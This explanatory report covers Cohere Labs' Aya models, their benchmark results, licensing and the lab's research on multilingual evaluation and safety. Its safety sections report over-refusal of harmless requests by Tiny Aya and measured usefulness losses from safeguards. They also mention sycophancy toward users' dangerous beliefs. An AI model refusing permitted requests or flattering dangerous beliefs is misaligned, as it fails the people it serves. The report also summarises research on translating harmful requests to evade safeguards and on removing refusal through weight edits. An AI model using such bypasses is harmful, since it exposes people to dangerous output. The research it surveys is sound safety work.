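These win rates come from m-ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the team machine-translated into the other 22 languages. GPT-4o was the judge. The 8B model also won 55.7% of comparisons with Qwen 2.5 7B and 70.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. The highest win rate in the abstract is the 32B model's 76.6% against Mixtral 8x22B. Its leads over stronger models were much smaller, with win rates of 54.0% against Llama 3.1 70B (more than twice its size), 53.6% against Qwen 2.5 32B and 51.8% against Gemma 2 27B.

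Dang and colleagues also tried a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, which raised the 8B model's win rate against Gemma by 9.3 points. They reported the stricter judge's figures, but a shift that large makes the 32B model's narrow leads over Gemma and Qwen weak evidence that it was better.

Expanse was behind on factual knowledge. The 32B model scored 66.9% on a translated version of the MMLU exam, compared with 75.0% for both Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. It was stronger in translation, where it scored highest of all the models tested, and in mathematics, where only Llama 3.1 70B beat it.

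Some outside evidence supports the translation result. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation, considered Expanse 32B and the newer Gemma 3 27B, and chose Expanse partly because it did better in more language pairs.

### Adding images with Aya Vision

In 2025 a team led by Saurabh Dash released Aya Vision, again in 8B and 32B sizes. It combines a multilingual language model with a vision encoder, which turns a picture into input the language model can use. Training on images can make a model worse at text, so the team merged the image-trained model with the text model. According to Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision*, a page about a later community project, merging at the 8B size recovered the text performance and raised the win rate on image tasks by 20.5%. *Equally Fluent in Many Languages*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Aya Vision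 beat multilingual rivals at understanding both text and images.

### Tiny Aya's return to breadth

Tiny Aya came out in February 2026 and covers 70 languages with only 3.35 billion parameters. Ten of the languages are African, including Malagasy and also Wolof, which Aya 101 lacked. Tiny Aya has no indigenous languages of the Americas. The family has five models:

- **Base** is the pretrained model, for developers to build on.
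- **Global** follows instructions in all the languages.
- **Earth** is strongest in the languages of Africa and West Asia.
- **Fire** is strongest in South Asian languages.
- **Water** is strongest in the languages of Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, began balancing the languages with the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. A tokenizer that has seen little Khmer breaks Khmer words into many pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use in Khmer. The team therefore set each language's share of the tokenizer's training text as follows:

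wᵢ = dᵢbᵢ / Σₙ dₙbₙ

Here dᵢ is a weight based on how much text the language has, and bᵢ is a weight for its "bucket", the group of languages that share its family and script. If one language has 90% of the text and another has 10%, and their bucket weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the second language's share rises from 10% to 25%. The finished tokenizer split text in scripts such as Khmer, Telugu and Gujarati into fewer pieces than rival tokenizers did.

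The team used the same groupings to balance the 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The instruction-tuning data was less balanced. English remained the largest language in every mixture because some datasets exist only in English.

To fill gaps in the instruction data, the team translated prompts and rewrote some to sound natural and refer to local life. Three teacher models (Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's Command A) then generated answers in the target language. Command A combined the strongest parts of all three answers into a new one, whereas arbitrage would have kept only the best answer.

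Training for one region improved the model there but weakened its safety and its ability to follow instructions elsewhere. The team therefore merged each regional model with the global one. The regional models scored an average of 5.5 points higher than Global at translating from English into South Asian languages, but only 1.7 points higher for African ones.

Salamanca and colleagues compared Global with other small models, including Qwen3.5 4B, which came out a few weeks after Tiny Aya:

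| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers, 66 languages | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Harder open-ended prompts, 66 languages | 67.4 | 65.8 | 76.7 |
| Translation from English, 66 languages (ChrF) | 43.5 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| School mathematics, 35 languages (%) | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| School mathematics, African languages (%) | 39.2 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| Multiple-choice exam, 42 languages (%) | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |

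Tiny Aya is therefore a good translator and writer for its size, but weaker at reasoning and factual knowledge outside the African languages. Its scores also varied much less between languages. On the first test, the standard deviation was 6.2 points, compared with 24.9 for Gemma. However, Tiny Aya covers all 66 languages, and its rivals may not have been trained on all of them.

For the open-ended tests, GPT-4.1 scored each answer on accuracy, fluency, coherence and following instructions. The team had dropped win rates because they could be misleading. For example, an early version of Tiny Aya beat Gemma more than 90% of the time in Welsh simply because it answered in Welsh.

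In a test of social etiquette, a Tiny Aya model beat Gemma in 39 of 75 countries. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 39 is barely more than half and the count compares the best of several Tiny Aya models with a single rival. All the Tiny Aya models judged etiquette better in English than in the local language.

### Safety across languages

On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, Tiny Aya Global gave safe answers 91.1% of the time on average and 87.0% in its worst language. Gemma 3 4B scored 88.7% and 79.9%. Qwen3 4B averaged 85.8% but scored only 1.6% in its worst language, Swahili, mostly because 91% of its answers there were invalid. Only 7% were unsafe.

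The regional models were less consistent across languages. Earth scored 77.5% in its worst language, lower than Gemma did in its own worst, although merging had already made all the regional models safer. Tiny Aya was also more cautious than its rivals. In a separate English test, Global refused 10.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as where to find "a murder of crows", compared with 3.6% for Gemma. But Global failed to refuse only 15.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 44.0% for Gemma.

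Salamanca and colleagues used Command A as the judge on MultiJail because it reflects Cohere's own safety priorities. Command A had also written the final version of many training answers, with instructions to make them safe. Tiny Aya may therefore have learned to give the kind of answer Command A rates as safe, which would inflate its score. In the lab's 2024 experiments, human raters found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did, so a check by native speakers would be more convincing than Tiny Aya's small lead over Gemma.

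### Running on a phone

Tiny Aya is small enough to work without an internet connection, which matters where connections are slow or expensive. To fit it on a phone, the team stored its parameters at lower precision, which reduced the model to 2.14 gigabytes. The compressed model produced about 10 tokens per second on an iPhone 13 and 32 on an iPhone 17 Pro. Compression lowered its score on the open-ended test by an average of 1.4 points, and by more in languages with little text on the web.

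### Independent tests and uptake

The most critical outside test of Tiny Aya appeared in October 2026. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested six model families on pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ by one inflection, and a model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

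| Languages, by amount of web text | Tiny Aya Base (3.35B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 7 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| Next 38 | 88.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% |
| Next 20 | 74.1% | 82.9% | 86.6% |
| Last 36 | 62.1% | 65.0% | 66.7% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that Tiny Aya "remains heavily skewed towards high resource languages" despite the lab's claim of balance, though they call it competitive for its size. The bottom row is a harsh test because it includes languages such as Gothic that Tiny Aya was not meant to cover. The third row is more worrying because it includes Gujarati and Welsh, which Tiny Aya does cover. Tiny Aya's score was 23 points lower there than in the top group, while Llama's was only 14 points lower, even though Llama officially supports just eight languages. Llama is more than twice as large, and judging grammar is a different skill from answering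 questions. Still, the lab's claim holds only in comparison with other small models, and mainly on the lab's own tests.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), which includes an audit of 23 model releases, calls the Aya family the "transparency exemplar" for how it reports multilingual results. Only four of the releases had multilingual safety tests, including Tiny Aya and Cohere's Command A. The audit also found that even the most transparent open-weight developers rarely check whether test questions have leaked into the training data.

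Other researchers have extended the models to languages that the lab left out. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned small parts of Expanse 8B for languages including Afrikaans, Welsh and Georgian. In Afrikaans, the average score rose from 36.8 to 44.3. Tuning randomly chosen parts raised it to 42.7, so most of the gain came from the extra training rather than the choice of parts.

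Members of Cohere Labs' community are extending Tiny Aya to handle images. So far they have trained it on images paired only with English text. It does best in Portuguese and Spanish and worst in Sinhala, Kinyarwanda and Oromo.

### Licences and public access

The licences of the later models rule out commercial use, unlike Aya 101's. Maginative's *Aya 23 is a New State-of-the-Art, Multilingual, Open Weights Model from Cohere* reported that the lab released Aya 23 under CC-BY-NC. This licence lets people copy and change the model for non-commercial purposes only. Expanse has the same licence plus an acceptable use policy, and users must submit a form and accept the conditions before they download it, according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya-Expanse-32B*. Tiny Aya has the same licence and policy, according to Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Global*. One likely reason for the change is that Aya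 23 and Expanse are based on Cohere's commercial Command models, whereas Aya 101 was based on a model that Google had already given away.

The later models are "open weights", as the lab calls them, but they don't meet the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for software, because their terms ban commercial use. Anyone can download them, study them and adapt them to a new language for research, which is impossible with a model available only through a company's website. But a start-up in Lagos that wants to sell a Hausa tutoring app would need separate permission to build it on Tiny Aya. Cohere may use the volunteers' data commercially, so the volunteers gave the company broader rights than it gives them in the later models.

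People who only want to use the models can chat with Tiny Aya for free on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that also hosts the weights. Cohere's developer documentation page *Aya Expanse* also describes a WhatsApp version of Expanse, which suits people who have a phone but no computer.

### The lab and the company

The lab could not have built these models without Cohere. The company supplied the base models for Aya 23 and Expanse, and the reward model that ranked their training answers. Cohere also waived its ban on training models on Command's output, as it had for Aya 101. A university group would need the same permission to repeat Aya 23's training.

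The two organisations also share people. The Expanse report lists 45 authors, of whom 33 worked for the company, 11 for the lab and one for both. Hooker, Fadaee, Ermis and Üstün in turn co-wrote the company's report on Command A. The lab distributes Cohere's commercial models alongside Aya on its Hugging Face page.

Cohere also benefits from this work. It has turned towards "sovereign AI", systems that governments and companies can run under their own control. These customers are likely to want models that work in their national languages and on their own hardware, and Aya gives Cohere experience with both.

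Hooker left in 2025 to found Adaption Labs, a start-up. The Tiny Aya report still lists her as an author, but the last three places in the list, which usually go to senior researchers, belong to Üstün, Kreutzer and Fadaee, who all worked on Aya 101. Üstün is now listed under Cohere instead of Cohere Labs.

Volunteers wrote training examples for Aya 101 but have had a smaller part in later models. The Tiny Aya report thanks 47 people, some of them Cohere employees, for checking the lists of common words in different languages that the team used to filter web text.

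## The case against English-centred testing and safety research, 2024 to 2026

While it built models, the lab also campaigned for governments and other developers to take languages besides English more seriously. It published its first policy paper on the subject, Cohere Labs' *The AI Language Gap* (2024), a month after Aya 23. The argument has four steps:

1. Leading models cover only a small share of the world's languages, partly because most languages lack good training data.
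2. Speakers of the other languages get worse service, from models that reflect Anglo-centric and North American views. As AI becomes part of economic life, these communities may fall behind.
3. Developers do most of their safety work in English, which leaves other speakers more exposed to harmful output.
4. Anyone can write to a model in any language. A malicious user can therefore translate a request to get round safeguards that work in English, and then harm people anywhere.

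The lab concludes that multilingual work makes every language model safer, including for English speakers. A longer version, *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), also covers cost. Companies usually charge by the token, so users pay more in languages that tokenizers split into more pieces.

The fourth step turns a question of fairness into one of common interest, and good evidence supported it. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating harmful requests into lower-resourced languages bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for higher-resourced languages. But the danger also depends on how well the model writes the language, as Aya 101's results in Zulu suggested. It is greatest where a model has become fluent in a language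 without learning to refuse harmful requests in it.

### Recommendations and uptake

The paper recommends that policymakers direct resources to multilingual research, support new datasets, recognise the link between languages and safety, and encourage researchers and communities to share knowledge. Cohere sells multilingual models and would probably benefit from such spending.

Six months later, in *Translating Safety*, Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) advised developers to work on multilingual safety at every stage of training, report which languages a model covers, and employ annotators from different cultures. Peppin and colleagues also write that including more languages in safety training can bring gains "across all contexts". The lab's own results were less consistent. Local harm in French rose after multilingual safety training, and merging models for three languages worked better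 than merging models for six.

There is little sign that governments acted on this advice. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues still described multilingual safety as often overlooked or absent in governance, although 16 companies had signed safety commitments in Seoul that year. Two official steps fit the recommendations but had other origins. A month before the lab's paper appeared, the World Economic Forum (2024) reported that Nigeria's government was backing a model for five lower-resourced languages. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, recognises linguistic diversity, but UN DESA's *Mind your language* credits this to a campaign that La Francophonie, the organisation of French-speaking countries, began in 2023.

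Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) describes a similar divide and also calls for fair ownership of data. In *AI Has a Language Problem*, the former Swiss diplomat Christian Schlaepfer accepts that the problem exists but considers calls for large investments in thousands of languages unrealistic. He wants policymakers to set criteria for choosing the languages where investment would benefit the most people. The lab also had to choose languages for Aya 23, and mostly chose those that Cohere's models already covered.

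### Cultural bias in a translated exam

Developers often test multilingual models on translated English exams, most commonly MMLU, which has 57 subjects, including US history and law. The lab led *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), a project to measure how much of MMLU depends on knowing particular places and cultures. Its 200 paid and volunteer annotators read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject.

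The annotators decided whether answering each question required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect, and picked the culture or region from a menu. At least three annotators read each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it. Singh and colleagues classed a question as "culturally sensitive" if it had any of these labels.

By this definition, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities but about 3% in science and mathematics. Every sampled question in the subject Moral Scenarios had a label, because the subject's instructions refer to moral standards in the US. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those that needed cultural knowledge, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African cultures.

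The published breakdown implies that about 11% of the exam's questions require knowledge of Western culture. Singh and colleagues, and later Peppin and colleagues, put the figure at 28%, but more than half of that 28% need only geographical knowledge, and some concern other parts of the world. The exam still has a clear Western slant, since most of the geographical questions are also about North America or Europe.

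To see whether this affected results, the team ranked 14 models on the whole sample and then on each part:

| Questions | Average number of rank changes per language | Average total places moved |
|---|---|---|
| Culturally sensitive | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| All others | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that relying on translated MMLU distorts rankings. But culture may explain only part of the difference. The "other" questions make up 72% of the sample, so rankings on them would stay close to the overall rankings whatever their subject. The sensitive questions are fewer, so rankings on them are less stable. They are also 56% humanities questions, so some models may have moved because they were better or worse at the humanities. Aya Expanse and Cohere's Command R models tended to rise on the sensitive questions, but most of these are about the West, so the rise does not show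 that the models serve other cultures better.

The team also released Global-MMLU, a version of the whole exam in 42 languages. Paid annotators checked the machine translations in four languages, and volunteers checked samples in 11 more. Another ten languages use professional translations that OpenAI had published, and 16 rely on machine translation alone. The corrections make the questions more accurate but do not reduce their American bias. The labels help with that bias by letting developers report scores on the two kinds of question separately.

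### Exams from local sources

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) avoids translation by using exams that people already take in their own countries, from school exams to driving licence tests. EPFL, a Swiss university, led the project, and the lab joined it. They gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. About 60% were newly collected, and the rest came from existing datasets.

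GPT-4o, the best model Romanou and colleagues tested, answered about 77% of questions correctly. But it scored 54.1% on Greek medical licensing questions, compared with 71.3% in Greek overall. Subjects differ in difficulty, so they also compared two kinds of history exam. In every language with both kinds except Telugu, GPT-4o did better on general history than on regional history. This is better evidence of missing local knowledge than the rank changes on MMLU, because it compares exams in the same subject.

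*Kaleidoscope* (Salazar et al., 2025) applies the same approach to questions with images. An open-science collaboration assembled its 20,911 questions, which cover 18 languages and 14 subjects, and Cohere hosts the project's website. Leading models did poorly in lower-resourced languages and on complex combinations of text and images.

*M-RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models, such as the one that scored Aya Expanse's training answers, in 23 languages. Their performance differed significantly between English and other languages, and was better where translations were good and the language had more data. If a reward model misjudges Hindi, the language model trained with it learns from those mistakes, so this weakness could affect the lab's own training as well as other developers'.

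### Whether Aya meets the lab's own standards

In April 2025, the lab turned to how researchers test open-ended answers. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) argue that the field is repeating mistakes that machine-translation researchers spent decades learning to avoid. Most test sets have fewer than 500 prompts per language, and most of the prompts are translations from English. Developers use different measures for the same test and sometimes don't state which languages they included.

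Kreutzer and colleagues recommend writing prompts in the language being tested, or at least checking the translations, and testing whether differences are statistically significant. They also recommend taking more care with averages across languages, reading the answers more closely, reporting more fully how developers prompt the models, and checking the judges.

They used Aya Expanse 8B to show why this matters. In one experiment, they took prompts that volunteers had written for the Aya Evaluation Suite in five languages, translated them into another language and back, and had GPT-4o compare the answers of Expanse and Gemma 2 9B. On the original prompts, Expanse's lead (its share of wins minus its share of losses) was 18 points. Translation usually increased it:

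| Translator | Change in Expanse's lead |
|---|---|
| Google Translate | +2 points |
| Command A | +5 points |
| NLLB | +6 points |
| Aya Expanse 32B | +14 points |

Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that Expanse handles translated prompts better because it saw so much translated text in training. They say its lead rose from 18 to 32 points on average, but those figures match only the result when Aya's own larger model did the translating. The effect was usually smaller, though still large enough to matter in a close comparison.

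Another experiment repeated the lab's earlier comparison of Expanse 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The results ranged from a 93-point lead for Expanse in Hebrew to a 21-point deficit in English. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to establish a significant difference, but 300 Chinese prompts were not.

By these standards, the original evaluation of Expanse was weak. Its win rates depended on machine-translated prompts and a model judge, and Dang and colleagues had compared the model with Qwen without significance tests. Tiny Aya, which came out after *Déjà Vu*, was better evaluated in some respects, because the team dropped win rates and reported how much scores varied between languages. But the team still relied on model judges, even though GPT-4 had missed much of the harm that people found in the Prism experiments. Aya 101 came closer to the standard here, because professional annotators had compared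 its answers.

Writing new prompts for every language would be slow and expensive. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* used machine translation to extend four tests to 198 languages. It found that tests covering the usual selection of languages overstate how well models perform in lower-resourced languages. Machine translation was not yet fully reliable for testing, but without it most languages would have no test.

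### How much safety research covers other languages

Lab members also examined the research literature. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis, Fadaee, Bach and Kreutzer reviewed nearly 300 publications and found a growing gap between English and other languages. Most safety training and testing methods were designed for higher-resourced languages, especially English.

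Lemofouet and colleagues object that this survey and two similar ones did not follow a formal review method with explicit research questions and rules for including papers. They also criticise the surveys for putting African languages in a general "low-resource" category and for not bringing together explanations of why safety training fails to carry over between languages.

Their own review follows PRISMA, a standard that requires authors to document how they searched and what they excluded. They narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50, using Claude Sonnet for part of the screening. They name only three safety or truthfulness benchmarks for African languages, one of which covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. That part of the objection is useful because a general category would hide this shortage.

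The complaint about method makes the earlier survey harder to check, but it doesn't show that the gap is smaller than Yong and colleagues reported. Lemofouet and colleagues largely agree that protection is weak outside English, but they cannot test whether the gap in research is growing because they left out studies that covered only English.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

On knowledge, the criticism of English-centred AI applies less to the newest models than to those of 2024. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) expanded the exam collection to 91 languages, 32 of them African, and more than 220,000 questions, on which guessing would score 25%. They asked each question in its original language and in English translation. They also separated widely documented facts about a region, such as major historical events, from knowledge found mostly in local sources, such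 as folk practices and regional cooking.

| Model | Documented regional facts, original language | Local knowledge, original language | All questions, original language | All questions, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 79.7% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% | 57.0% | 67.3% | 64.7% |
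| Aya Expanse 32B | 57.2% | 38.7% | 48.0% | 55.1% |
| Tiny Aya Global | 35.9% | 30.1% | 34.9% | 40.8% |

The commercial models, which newer versions have since replaced, did better on average in the exams' original languages than in English, so users no longer lost accuracy by writing in their own language. Translation may exaggerate this advantage, since GPT-5.5 produced the English versions and names for local foods or legal terms can lose their meaning. Most open-weight models, including Aya's, still did better in English. Aya's averages include languages that the lab never meant its models to cover.

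Local knowledge remained a weakness for every model. The four commercial models tested averaged 14.5 points lower on it than on documented regional facts. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into these categories and agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

Safety has improved less evenly. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested four open-weight models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared each model with a copy whose tendency to refuse they had removed by altering its weights. This let them separate the effects of safety training from the model's general skill in a language. They measured two things:

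- **Safety gain** is how much lower the model's rate of unsafe answers is than the altered copy's.
- **Safety cost** is how often a judge finds the altered copy more helpful on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The extra cost for a language L is:

extra cost = cost in L − cost in English

If the judge preferred the altered copy for 40% of requests in English and 50% in Korean, for example, the extra disadvantage for Korean speakers would be 10 percentage points.

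The models lost more usefulness in most of the other languages than in English, and in most of these the safety gain was also smaller. Some of the loss came from refusals, but on two of the three sets of requests the models mostly answered and gave less useful detail. In Chinese, the safety gain was almost the same as in English, but most of the models lost more usefulness.

The gap in protection has narrowed in some models. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B had fairly even safety gains across the six languages, although the drawbacks of their safeguards still varied by language. Qwen3 32B's safeguards seemed to have few drawbacks for speakers of some languages, but only because they often failed to engage outside English.

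These results have limits. GPT-4o produced all the non-English prompts by translation, which *Déjà Vu* advises against, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers. The four models are older than the commercial ones in INCLUDE-2.0. The results are evidence that uneven safety persists in models people can download, but they don't establish how large the gap is in the strongest commercial models.

In the 2026 position paper *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues give a much starker figure, writing that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. The two problems they describe, more harmful answers and less relevant ones, closely match findings from 2024, so the figure may describe older models.

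*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for treating safety as a choice between refusing and complying. A model can score well on these benchmarks by not giving dangerous instructions, yet still agree with a user's dangerous belief.

### Whether English safety training carries over

Developers might reply that separate safety work for each language is unnecessary because a model trained to refuse in English will also refuse in other languages. Early studies gave this some support. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) found some evidence that English safety training carried over, but still called for direct work in other languages. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that training in a higher-resourced language reduced harmful answers, while training in lower-resourced languages brought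 little or no improvement.

That result is evidence against simply translating safety data into every language. But Aya Safe did benefit from translated data, even in Zulu, possibly because Google had pretrained Aya's base model on Zulu. Lemofouet and colleagues cite several studies that also suggest safety training works best in languages the model learned well in pretraining.

Newer methods strengthen the reply. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Bansal and Mishra in which safety training in a carefully chosen set of languages carried over to many others. Bu and colleagues trained models to represent the same request similarly across languages, which improved safety without requiring example answers in each language. Other researchers found that models represent refusal similarly across the languages covered by their safety training.

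The lab also relies on this effect. Peppin and colleagues recommend adding even limited multilingual data because its benefits can spread, so the disagreement is mainly about how much work each language needs. Dangers that people recognise everywhere may need less work in each language than the lab's policy papers imply, provided the model has had enough pretraining in that language.

Local dangers are harder to cover with English-centred safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. A model trained in English to refuse requests about poison could still make that mistake if it doesn't know what the products are.
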